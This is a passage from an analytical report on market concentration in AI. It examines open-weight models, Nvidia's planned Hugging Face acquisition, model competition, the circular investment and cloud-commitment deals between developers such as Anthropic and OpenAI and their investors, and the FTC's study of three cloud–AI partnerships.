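These case studies can't show how common dependence is. Kaltheuner and Saari chose well-known companies whose troubles illustrated their argument, so they were unlikely to include a start-up that runs its models on a German server without trouble. Saari and Wu picked their 19 clouds by market presence, recent announcements and prominence in policy debates, then checked the list with experts. They call the work exploratory and say it isn't a full picture of the European market.

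A better test would take every European AI company founded in, say, 2020, including those that later failed, and record who supplied each one over the following years. It would also need to compare them with companies in other industries. Most small software companies use an American cloud whether or not they work on AI, so some of the apparent dependence in AI may just reflect how companies now buy computing.

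### Openness and dependence

David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in 2023 that open-weight models do much less than they seem to for companies that want to escape the concentration of computing power without building anything on CoreWeave's scale. They published a revised version in Nature in 2024, as *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*. Two of the three are from the AI Now Institute, so the paper is part of the critics' own case.

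The authors agree that openness has benefits, because outsiders can inspect an open model to some extent, reuse it and adapt it. But a model also needs data, skilled labour, programming frameworks and a great deal of compute, and publishing its parameters provides none of these. The two most widely used frameworks came from Meta and Google, which gain when outside developers learn to build AI in ways that fit the companies' systems. A company that releases a model can also use the improvements outsiders make for free. The authors accuse companies of using the word "open" to win lighter regulation while control of the underlying resources does not change.

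European cloud providers are a good test because they are free to download the best open-weight models. In June 2026, most weren't offering those models. The largest model at IONOS, a German provider, had led the field in mid-2024. Scaleway did better, with a model close to the frontier of late 2025. Hetzner rented out servers but had no ready-made service for running models.

Large models are expensive to keep available even when nobody is using them. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them holds 640 and the model needs a second server. At the neocloud price of $34 an hour per server, two servers cost almost $600,000 a year, regardless of how many customers use the model. A hyperscaler can use idle chips for its own products, according to Kaltheuner and Saari, whereas a small cloud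 has to absorb the loss.

The paper's central point therefore holds up well. It's less convincing as a reason to dismiss open models, because running a model costs far less than training one. A customer that dislikes its cloud provider can move an open-weight model to another provider or buy the two servers, which it can't do with a model available only through Microsoft or Amazon. The customer still depends on someone for chips, but has escaped one supplier's power over price and terms.

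Open models also need a place where developers can find them, and for most of the world that is Hugging Face. More than 18 million people use it to share over 3 million models, according to Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*. Nvidia agreed on 3 September 2026 to buy the company for $12,930,300,000. (The odd figure looks like a joke, since 129303 is the number that computers use for the hugging-face emoji.)

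Nvidia has not yet bought Hugging Face, although Kaltheuner and Saari have already cited it as a start-up bought by Nvidia. On 4 December the deal still needed regulators' approval, and the companies hoped to complete it in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Nvidia's upheaval in November had not changed the plan. The board reinstated Huang eleven days after he left, and he returned as chief executive on 1 December.

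Huang promised that Hugging Face would continue to support every model builder, cloud and type of chip. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) interpreted the purchase as an attempt to increase Nvidia's control over the software that developers use. The US Justice Department has asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to harm rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026).

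Nvidia wouldn't need to ban rival chips to steer developers toward its own. If Hugging Face's tools worked with each new Nvidia chip on the first day and with AMD's three months later, developers would have a reason to choose Nvidia's. A promise to support rival chips doesn't rule this out unless it also covers how soon and how well they will be supported.

The department has also asked about Groq, the inference-chip start-up. Nvidia paid $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hired its top executives, but Groq remained a formally separate company. Air Street Press counted the deal as an acquisition. Officials are examining whether Nvidia structured the deal this way to avoid a merger review.

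### Competition among models

Model developers face much stronger competition than chip designers do. By late 2026 the best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, were some months behind the leading closed ones. Kaltheuner and Saari, who have no reason to play down concentration, wrote in June that models such as DeepSeek and Qwen had caught up with frontier models. By September they were reporting that customers were turning to open-weight models because these are often good enough and cheaper.

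American companies are among those customers. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) reports that the Republican chairs of two US House committees named Airbnb and DoorDash as users of Chinese models. The chairs saw this as a security risk and wanted American alternatives. Their concern matters less for a test of dependence than the fact that large companies were able to switch to a foreign supplier and chose to do so.

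Roodman found that the price of a given level of performance fell 13-fold a year. At that rate, a customer willing to use a model half a year behind the best could expect to pay little more than a quarter of what that performance cost when it was new, so the leading developers can charge a premium only for what their newest models do better.

Akimitsu measured competition with data from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one account. On 20 July 2026, the largest model provider had 19 per cent of usage and no other reached 16 per cent. The HHI was 1,149, below the American threshold of 1,800. Chinese developers accounted for about 66 per cent of usage and American developers for 33 per cent.

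These figures cover the people most likely to switch models, since OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy. They leave out people who use ChatGPT or another chatbot directly, companies that buy models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud, developers with their own contracts, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. Akimitsu warns that the figures are a snapshot of one platform, not a census.

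They also measure use rather than spending. Suppose the American models on OpenRouter cost six times as much as the Chinese ones for the same amount of use. The Chinese developers' 66 per cent of usage would then bring in only 25 per cent of the money:

66 ÷ (66 + 33 × 6) = 25%

The sixfold difference is an assumption, but it's close to the gap Martindale reported between flagship and mid-tier models. A few American companies could therefore collect most of the revenue even if the HHI for usage is low.

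A count of new models is consistent with the OpenRouter data. Akimitsu reports an HHI of about 490 for the organisations that released frontier models in 2025, but this count gives a model that hardly anyone used the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. By country, the same releases look highly concentrated, with an HHI of about 4,000, because Chinese organisations produced 48 per cent of them and American ones 41 per cent. Competition between Chinese and American developers gives a European company a choice of suppliers, but not a local supplier.

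The combined evidence on switching and prices is good enough to reject the idea that one or two companies control access to capable models. It is much less relevant to chips and data centres. Chinese open-weight models can run on Huawei's chips, but most buyers outside China still run them on Nvidia's.

### Where the money could go

In *How Europe Can Escape a Captured AI Ecosystem* (2026), Kaltheuner and Saari accept that the AI market is heavily concentrated and "also in flux". They don't expect any technological change by itself to remove the power of Nvidia and the hyperscalers. But they think it's still undecided which stage of the supply chain will earn most of the profit, and they set out what might happen if models become interchangeable.

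In one scenario, customers pay little more for a model than it costs to run, and profits move to hardware. Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the memory makers would gain, as would the hyperscalers, which can run models at scale most cheaply. Europe's dependence would move from models to compute.

Kaltheuner and Saari's argument leaves out a step. Suppose a customer pays $1 for a task, of which 40 cents covers compute and 60 cents goes to the model developer. If competition forces the developer to give up nearly all of its 60 cents, the saving goes first to the customer. Compute suppliers still receive 40 cents, though this is now nearly all the revenue from the task. They gain only if customers buy more tasks or if they can raise their own prices. Nvidia's margins suggest that it could raise prices, at least during a shortage. If Google, AMD and Huawei supplied enough good chips, customers would keep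 more of the saving. This would be the best outcome for Europe, but Kaltheuner and Saari don't develop it.

In their other scenario, which comes from the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Akash Kapur, AI developers respond to cheap models by moving into applications, especially agents, which carry out tasks for users. Once an agent has access to a company's accounts and has learned to handle its invoices, including the exceptions, replacing it could cost more than accepting a price rise. Customers would then depend on the developer as well as on the cloud behind it. Anthropic's move into Lovable's business is an early example of this.

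Chip supply matters most in the first scenario, while in the second it is urgent to require compatible systems before companies hand their work over to agents. Kaltheuner and Saari want European governments to track where the market is going instead of planning for only one outcome, and to use public purchasing to create demand for models that customers can move. Their advice is sensible, and more cautious than most of what the AI Now Institute has published. But Europe remains dependent in both scenarios, so neither would count as evidence against their view of the hyperscalers.

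The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (November 2026) also argues that AI agents could give a few companies more control over markets and politics. An agent that books a hotel filters out some options before its user sees them, much as a search engine does, and it may not show the user a list at all. The company behind the agent could charge hotels to be included or favour its own services.

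The title's claim that the gatekeepers will be the same ones is less certain. Google and Microsoft have a large advantage because they already hold the email, calendars and documents that an agent needs. But OpenAI and Anthropic are newer companies with strong agents, and if they win, the gatekeepers will be different even if there are just as few of them. OpenRouter's customers can change models in minutes because they have nothing else to move, whereas an agent's user would have to move passwords, payment details and months of instructions. Competition among agents will therefore depend heavily on whether companies let users transfer these.

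## Public records of investments tied to cloud and chip purchases

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia own shares in AI developers that buy computing from them. Critics call this circular spending, because the developers' purchases return the investors' money to them. For years, outsiders had to judge these deals mostly from announcements. When Anthropic prepared to list its shares in the autumn of 2026, it had to publish many of its contract terms, which are the best evidence so far of how much money returns to investors this way.

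### Credits, equity and committed spend

Cloud credits are the simplest arrangement. A provider gives a start-up, say, $100,000 of free use that expires after a year or two. The provider pays only the cost of running the servers, and the start-up writes its software around the provider's services before paying for them. The UK competition authority has also examined this practice.

Some investors pay for shares partly in cloud use instead of cash. Kaltheuner and Saari cite a press report that most of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI went to cloud computing. Other investors pay in cash, and the developer signs a contract to spend a minimum amount on cloud services, which is called committed spend. Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic combine equity and committed spend.

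Suppose an investor pays 10 for a stake in a developer. The developer spends 8 of it on the investor's cloud, and serving that demand costs the investor 4. The investor's net outlay is:

10 − 8 + 4 = 6

Paying 2 in cash and 8 in credits gives the same result, since the investor spends the 2 plus the 4 it costs to honour the credits. Either way, it gets a stake worth 10 for 6. It could pay 14 for that stake and be no worse off than an ordinary investor who paid 10, so a cloud company can outbid investors that have nothing to sell to the developer.

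The discount depends on the investor having spare capacity. In a shortage, the investor could have sold the same servers to another customer for 8 and made a profit of 4, so giving up that profit raises the real cost of the stake to 10. AI computing has been scarce for much of the time since 2023, so the discount in many of these deals was probably smaller than the example suggests.

The investor reports the 8 as revenue and 4 of it as operating profit. The 10 it paid doesn't count as an expense, because it bought an asset. If its cloud sales to everyone else grew from 100 to 110, the deal would lift reported growth from 10 to 18 per cent. The sale is real, since the developer gets the computing, but a shareholder could easily overestimate how much of the growth would remain if the cloud company stopped investing in its customers.

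Committed spend also makes it harder for the developer to switch providers. Suppose the investor charges 8 for a service and a rival offers the same service for 6. A developer that is free to move saves 2 by switching. A developer that owes the investor 8 whether or not it uses the service would pay 14 in total if it switched, so the rival would have to give its service away to compete.

### From exclusive deals to mutual dependence

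In 2023 the AI Now Institute argued that start-ups building models had to obtain credits or make another deal with a large technology company. Big research labs got deep discounts. The institute attributed both OpenAI's move to a for-profit structure and Microsoft's $10 billion investment to OpenAI's need for compute. The institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* (2025), a chapter of *Artificial Power*, reports that OpenAI got Microsoft's cloud at a fraction of the usual cost, while Microsoft got billions of dollars in cloud commitments and a share of OpenAI's future revenue.

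In 2025, the institute described the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI as "mutual dependence". OpenAI could already use other clouds by then, but Microsoft still received 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue and kept access to its intellectual property. Microsoft's Azure was the only cloud that could offer OpenAI's models to software developers, and OpenAI was paying Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services.

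Later events fit this description quite well. In October 2025, Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company. In the same deal, Microsoft in effect exchanged its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new computing contracts for OpenAI's commitment to buy $250 billion of Azure services.

### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has signed computing contracts worth $730.4 billion, according to AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). This total counts contracts at face value, including maximum amounts that OpenAI may never spend. Oracle has about $300 billion of the total and Microsoft has $250 billion. Amazon has $248 billion in contracts from OpenAI and Anthropic together, of which about $138 billion is from OpenAI after subtracting Anthropic's minimum commitment.

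Based on those three contracts, OpenAI's suppliers have an HHI of about 3,200, roughly the same as three equal suppliers would have. The largest contract is with Oracle, which has only 4 per cent of the cloud market, so OpenAI isn't buying only from the three leading clouds.

The deal with Amazon is closer to the critics' example. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that Amazon would invest $50 billion, with $15 billion at the start and the rest subject to conditions. OpenAI also expanded its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud by $100 billion. If Amazon invests the full $50 billion, that money could cover a little over a third of what OpenAI has promised to spend with it. If Amazon invests only the first $15 billion, the share is about 11 per cent.

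These are promises, and public records contain little information about payment. OpenAI has not published a prospectus, and AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of its contracts. OpenAI's spending plans, which are not debts, also change quickly. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors in February that its future compute spending would be $600bn, then raised the figure to $856bn five months later.

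Suppliers depend on those promises. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, while investors had expected about $70 billion. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a series of posts comparing company filings, records that CoreWeave's shares fell 8 per cent that day, Oracle's 6 per cent and Nvidia's 3 per cent. The report is the most likely cause of the falls, though the timing doesn't prove it. OpenAI's signed contracts equal nearly fifteen years of revenue at $50 billion a year.

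### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's filings are much more informative. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the terms in the original October prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amended minimum commitments, including an increase in Google's from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion. The table shows what the investors have paid for shares under their latest agreements and what Anthropic owes them in return.

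| Investor | Paid for shares | Further funding, with conditions | Anthropic's minimum spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $10.0 billion | up to $20 billion | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Amazon | $5.0 billion | up to $15 billion | $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Microsoft | some of an announced $5 billion | any remainder | $44.9 billion by May 2033 |

Anthropic owes the minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity. It can end the agreements only if a supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, although it can also cancel parts of the Microsoft deal if Microsoft doesn't deliver.

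Google's further $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic had drawn none of it by the end of June. Amazon's money becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones, which ties the funding to growth in the business that Amazon supplies. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, notes that Google's revenue targets and Amazon's capacity units are blacked out in the published contracts, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are.

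A company's announcements can differ from its contracts. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that Amazon announced in April 2026 that it would invest $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion later, but Anthropic's prospectus gives the later amount as up to $15 billion. The prospectus is the better source because Anthropic is legally liable for its contents.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. They were meant to convert into shares, but converting them would have taken Amazon above its 12 per cent ownership cap. When the loans fall due, Amazon can recover the money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

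Broadcom's financing is the most circular. Anthropic leases chip equipment from Broadcom, which has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (promises to pay later) in place of rent. Anthropic can't draw any of that amount in cash. The notes normally carry 9 per cent annual interest, which is added to the debt each quarter. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent becomes about $1.56 billion after five years. Anthropic gets chips without using its cash, and Broadcom takes the risk that Anthropic won't be able to pay.

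Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary widely. Its minimum commitments to the three cloud providers add up to $276 billion. AIStockWire counts $441.7 billion that Anthropic can't cancel and $671.5 billion in all. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives at least $475 billion for cloud services and up to $750 billion when chip leases are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, rounds the total to $800 billion.

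The larger totals include contracts that Anthropic could leave early. Its agreements with SpaceX, for example, have grown to as much as $120.5 billion, but after March 2027 either company can end them on 90 days' notice. Other amounts depend on chips that suppliers won't deliver until 2028 or later. Treating $800 billion as money Anthropic owes therefore overstates its obligations, perhaps by several hundred billion dollars.

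Anthropic's actual spending is less than 5 per cent of the three clouds' minimums, even by the higher of two figures. Zinner puts compute and infrastructure at 55 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $9 billion. Kahn reports $2.4 billion for serving customers and $9.7 billion for research, a total of $12.1 billion. This total may be higher because the research figure includes other costs.

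### How much of the spending is circular

In the worked example, the investor supplies all the money the developer spends on its cloud, but Google and Amazon supply a much smaller share of Anthropic's spending. The $15 billion they paid under their 2026 agreements is about 6 per cent of the $231.3 billion that Anthropic must spend with them. If they also paid all the conditional amounts, the total of $50 billion would cover 22 per cent. Earlier investments raise these shares somewhat, but most of the money has to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

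Amazon also stands to gain far more from its shares in Anthropic than from selling it computing. In a November *Adding it Up* post, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) reports that Amazon valued its stake at $238.7 billion at the end of September. At Amazon's current cloud margin of 39 per cent, Anthropic's $110 billion in computing purchases would bring in about $43 billion of operating profit over almost ten years. Amazon's valuation of the stake is not cash and could fall quickly. Anthropic values the notes that make up part of the stake at $15.7 billion less than Amazon does.

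In *Licensed to Loot*, the Balanced Economy Project goes further than most critics, arguing that an alliance of technology and finance companies has manufactured the data-centre boom and that organic consumer demand did not drive it. As an example, it cites a partnership between Microsoft, Nvidia and the asset manager BlackRock that aims to raise up to $100 billion.

Anthropic's accounts are hard to reconcile with the claim about demand. Its revenue rose to $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026, about fourteen times that of a year earlier, and about 80 per cent came from businesses that pay according to use. Some of those businesses may be spending investors' money too, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also customers of Anthropic, but demand on this scale would be extremely difficult to manufacture.

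The group has a stronger case when it asks governments to force companies to disclose who owns and finances AI infrastructure. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which were identified by name in both the prospectus and the partner's filings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, refers to its commitment to invest $20 billion in "a private company". Anthropic has agreed to spend about $11.6 billion with the cloud company Akamai, but its prospectus doesn't mention Akamai. These omissions may be legal, but they make it impossible to add up circular spending across the industry.

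### Chipmakers' investments in their customers

Nvidia's high margins make the same kind of deal cheaper for it than for a cloud company. If Nvidia pays 10 for a stake and the developer spends 8 of it on chips that cost 2 to make, Nvidia's net outlay is 4. This assumes that Nvidia couldn't have sold the chips to another buyer, but for most of the past three years it could have.

In September 2025 Nvidia announced a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Many commentators treated the letter as a finished deal. Nvidia's part of the funding round that OpenAI announced in February 2026 was $30 billion. Nvidia had also announced an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic in November 2025, alongside an investment by Microsoft.

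Huang puts the cost of one gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion, so 10 gigawatts would cost $500 billion. Nvidia's $30 billion would pay for 6 per cent of that, so Nvidia is not paying for most of its own sales. But the investment may support more spending than its own amount, because a developer with more equity can borrow more, and Nvidia's involvement may reassure lenders.

Nvidia also supports smaller cloud companies by renting from them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* post on the price of a gigawatt (2026) calculates that Nvidia pays the data-centre company IREN between $18.2 million and $18.7 million a year per megawatt under a five-year contract. Microsoft's five-year contract with IREN works out at $9.7 million a year per megawatt. The difference might mean that Nvidia is subsidising a customer, but rental prices also rose in 2026, and the two contracts may cover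 different equipment.

Guarantees can have a similar effect without any money changing hands. Kaltheuner and Saari cite reports that Google backed a $35 billion chip deal for Anthropic, and that Nvidia signed a $6.3 billion order with CoreWeave. Under the order, Nvidia agreed to buy capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell to others. They compare this support to "private industrial policy" because it lets a few companies decide which others can afford to build. The comparison is fair, since a guarantee can determine whether a new cloud gets a loan, even though it may never appear in any company's revenue.

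AMD has done the reverse, granting OpenAI the right in October 2025 to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the shares in stages as it buys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets. The shares are a form of discount, and American accounting rules require AMD to subtract their value from its revenue. When Nvidia buys a customer's shares at a fair price, it subtracts nothing. AMD's revenue is therefore a better guide than Nvidia's to what the customer is really paying.

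AMD probably needed to offer such generous terms to win business away from Nvidia. Deals like this can help a challenger enter a concentrated market, so banning all investments tied to purchases could protect Nvidia.

### Bargaining power and lock-in

Developers with several suppliers can use competing offers to negotiate better terms. Anthropic rents from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller companies, and it has limited its investors' influence. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. Anthropic also has over $200 billion, so it can wait for a better offer. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion on hand in October, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the share sale raised another $81.3 billion.

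Anthropic bargained with several companies, but its minimum payments to the three largest cloud providers, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, make up 63 per cent of the commitments that AIStockWire classes as non-cancellable.

The dependence is also less mutual than the AI Now Institute suggests, at least for Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. Cape Fear Advisors compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each supplier's revenue and found ratios of 4.1 per cent for Alphabet, 2.1 per cent for Microsoft and 1.5 per cent for Amazon, compared with 63 per cent for SpaceX and 39 per cent for Akamai. The commitments to Amazon equal about 6 per cent of its cloud revenue. Amazon could absorb the loss of Anthropic's business, but Anthropic would struggle to replace Amazon's capacity in a shortage.

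The faster Anthropic grows, the less the contracts constrain it. Spread evenly over their terms, the three minimums come to roughly $35 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was already spending on compute at an annual rate of nearly $40 billion. If its needs double, it can buy more than half of its computing wherever it likes, and suppliers will want that business. If its needs fall by half, it will owe the three cloud providers more than it wants to spend on all its computing.

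Anthropic's customers have made no comparable commitments. In June, businesses had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services, according to Kahn, and many can reduce their use or leave at short notice. The bargaining-power reading therefore fits the boom, when developers are mostly negotiating over new capacity, but the lock-in reading would fit a slump much better.

### What a downturn would do

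Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like those of the railway age could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Wheeler formerly chaired the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator. The railways are a reasonable precedent, because many American lines went bankrupt after the panic of 1893 and bankers led by J. P. Morgan combined them into a few large systems.

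The contracts make Wheeler's prediction more plausible. A developer short of money would first cancel its flexible contracts with newer suppliers, which look like evidence of competition today. Anthropic, for example, could leave SpaceX on 90 days' notice from the spring of 2027 but would still owe Google, Amazon and Microsoft their minimums. The newer suppliers also depend far more on a few customers, and some, such as CoreWeave, carry heavy debts.

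In a crash, the large cloud companies could fall back on profits from their other businesses. The AI Now Institute argues that they could also use their data centres for ordinary cloud work and let some leases lapse, leaving electricity companies and their customers to pay for unneeded power plants. It estimates that utilities' minimum contracts with large users last only two years on average. But it concedes that buildings designed for AI chips are harder to convert. The sums at risk have also grown a great deal since it wrote. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would lose heavily on their stakes in AI developers too, but they could still end up with a larger share of the market.

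Other buyers might acquire the assets first. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the boom to the late-1990s fibre-optic building that preceded the telecoms crash, and expects that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply. After the telecoms crash, internet companies used the leftover cables at low cost, including some companies founded after the cables were laid. AI chips lose value much faster than cables, so a buyer in 2028 might get useful buildings and power connections but old computers.

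Government rescues could also affect which companies survive. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse them. *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026) takes the same position in the US Senate and points to the opaque debt behind the data-centre boom. Refusing to rescue investors is easy to defend, but on its own it would probably speed up the consolidation Wheeler fears, because indebted newcomers would fail before Amazon or Google.

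Merger policy would then matter a great deal. American guidelines allow a company to buy a failing competitor even if the deal would normally harm competition, but only if the failing firm has looked for a less harmful buyer and found none. If officials enforced that condition strictly, a reasonable offer from an infrastructure fund could prevent a large cloud company from using the exception. In a crash, officials would have to decide quickly, while many companies were running out of cash.

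## The US Federal Trade Commission's study of three AI partnerships

Anthropic's prospectus sets out what the company owes its investors, but not what those investors hoped to gain. The FTC obtained some evidence of their aims in 2024, when it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over contracts and internal documents about their partnerships. FTC staff described their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The report is strong evidence about the terms of the deals, but much weaker evidence about harm to competition, which staff did not try to measure.

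### The orders of January 2024

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the Commission require a company to answer specific questions in writing about its business, conduct and relations with other companies, even if the Commission doesn't suspect anyone of breaking the law. The Commission can publish what it learns if that serves the public interest, but it has to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Staff therefore blacked out many names and figures, and most of the internal documents they quote come from an unnamed "CSP", or cloud service provider.

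Ordinary merger review had given the FTC little information about these deals. American law requires companies to notify the authorities before certain large acquisitions. Microsoft did not report its OpenAI investment because it didn't amount to control, according to Fortune (2024). Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, accused the technology companies of structuring their deals to avoid the notification law. The FTC had used section 6(b) to look into a similar gap before, in a study published in 2021 of 616 transactions that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had completed over about ten years without having to report them.

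Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said the study would examine whether the partnerships let dominant firms "exert undue influence or gain privileged access" (Fortune, 2024). The FTC ordered the companies to provide their agreements and the reasons behind them, evidence of each company's influence over its partner, and senior managers' analyses of the effect on competition. It also requested information about competition for inputs such as chips, and anything the companies had already given to other governments.

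Staff chose the three partnerships because press reports indicated that they were the largest. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and staff added public information up to January 2025. The internal documents therefore predate OpenAI's contracts with Oracle and Amazon and most of the commitments in Anthropic's prospectus. Staff collected documents only from the partners, and none from smaller cloud providers or from AI developers without such a deal.

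### Investments and required cloud spending

| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | at least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | at least $3 billion |

These figures come from announcements, company accounts and press reports, so the FTC's legal powers don't make them more reliable. They also combine money paid with money promised. Google's total includes an agreement to invest "up to" $2 billion, and Microsoft's includes $13 billion that its accounts call "funding commitments".

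The critics' description of an investor's money coming straight back as revenue fits Amazon's and Google's early deals with Anthropic much better than their recent ones. Amazon's first $4 billion equalled the amount Anthropic agreed to spend on Amazon's cloud over five years. Google's $2.55 billion could have covered at most 85 per cent of Anthropic's minimum spending with Google. Under their 2026 agreements, the two companies had paid Anthropic an amount equal to about 6 per cent of its new spending minimums.

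FTC staff used the term "circular spending" themselves. At least one company had said publicly that the investment and the cloud contract were separate, partly because different teams handled them, but staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw a link between the two. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its strategic reasons for a partnership.

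A cloud company also noted that it would lose little if its partner ran out of money, because it could resell the servers or use them itself. That was a sensible calculation during a shortage, but the company could lose more in a slump, when other customers would be cutting back too.

### The other terms

Few of the terms applied in the same way to all three partnerships. Staff had to protect confidential information, so they often wrote that a term applied to "at least one" partnership, which could mean one, two or all three.

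| Term | How many partnerships | Public example |
|---|---|---|
| Equity or rights to profits | All three | Amazon's and Google's non-voting shares in Anthropic |
| Revenue sharing | All three in press reports, more than one in internal documents | None confirmed by name |
| Required cloud spending | All three | Anthropic's $4 billion commitment to Amazon |
| Limits on dealing with other clouds | More than one | Microsoft as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider |
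| Access to the developer's core technology | More than one | Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology |
| Exchange of employees | At least one | None |
| Financial reporting required by contract | At least one | None |
| Joint chip design | More than one | Amazon's work with Anthropic, Microsoft's with OpenAI |

Owning part of a developer did not always give a cloud company formal control. In at least one partnership, the cloud company's executives could advise the developer, and at least one cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and the investor Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. Some of the companies had considered that a cloud partner might eventually buy its developer outright, though others were less keen on the idea. FTC staff noted that some cloud companies used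 their rights more than others.

Some restrictions were less obvious than exclusivity. At least one developer couldn't release a new model to its own customers before offering it on its partner's cloud, or reserve a better version for them. This removed one of the easiest ways for the developer to persuade businesses to buy from it directly instead of through the cloud company.

In return, the developers got discounts on computing, some of them significantly larger than certain discounts the cloud companies advertised. Advertised discounts could themselves be large. Google, for instance, offered about 56 per cent off some AI services to customers who committed for three years. But FTC staff didn't study the discounts that other big customers negotiated privately, so the developers may have received a special price for being partners or the usual price for a very large order.

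Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI. In 2020, Microsoft described it as one of the five most powerful publicly disclosed supercomputers in the world.

Access to technology could increase or reduce competition. One cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" that would let it learn about frontier models until its own were competitive. If that worked, customers would eventually have another developer to choose from. But executives at one cloud company agreed that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when they were already investing in a partner. In that case, the partnership may have left customers with one fewer developer.

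The partners shared knowledge in several ways. One company described employees working inside its partner's teams as "the primary vehicle" for transferring technical know-how. At least one cloud company could access the text or other output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. One document describes a cloud company receiving weekly revenue trends.

Knowledge of future demand may be even more valuable. One cloud company called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure" and expected this knowledge to make its chips, networks and data centres more competitive. Chips and data centres take years to design and build, so a company that knows how a leading developer expects to train its models can start on the right equipment before its rivals.

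The cloud companies gained some of this knowledge directly through joint chip design. Anthropic worked with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, on future Trainium accelerators, and OpenAI helped test and refine Microsoft's Maia chip. At least one cloud company also wanted to ensure that a major developer was not training its models only on a competitor's chips. Their collaboration on chips probably helps competition more than any other part of the partnerships, because a chip that works well for Anthropic is a more credible alternative to Nvidia's for everyone else.

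### Access to computing, switching costs and sensitive information

Staff identified three "areas to watch" from these terms. One was access to inputs, mainly computing power. A cloud company that owns part of an AI developer also rents servers to that developer's rivals, and it might earn more by turning them away.

Suppose a cloud company owns a stake in one AI developer, its partner, and makes a profit of 10 from serving a rival developer. If it refuses to serve the rival, the rival loses customers and the partner's profits rise by 20. With a 15 per cent stake, the cloud company gains 3 and loses 10 by refusing, so serving the rival is more profitable. With a 60 per cent stake, it gains 12 and loses 10, so refusing is more profitable. But if the rival can rent similar servers elsewhere, the cloud company loses 10 by refusing and gains nothing.

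FTC staff recognised that the danger depends on the alternatives available. Amazon's stake in Anthropic is capped at 12 per cent, so the shares alone give Amazon little reason to turn other developers away. Amazon also profits when Anthropic rents more servers, which strengthens that incentive somewhat.

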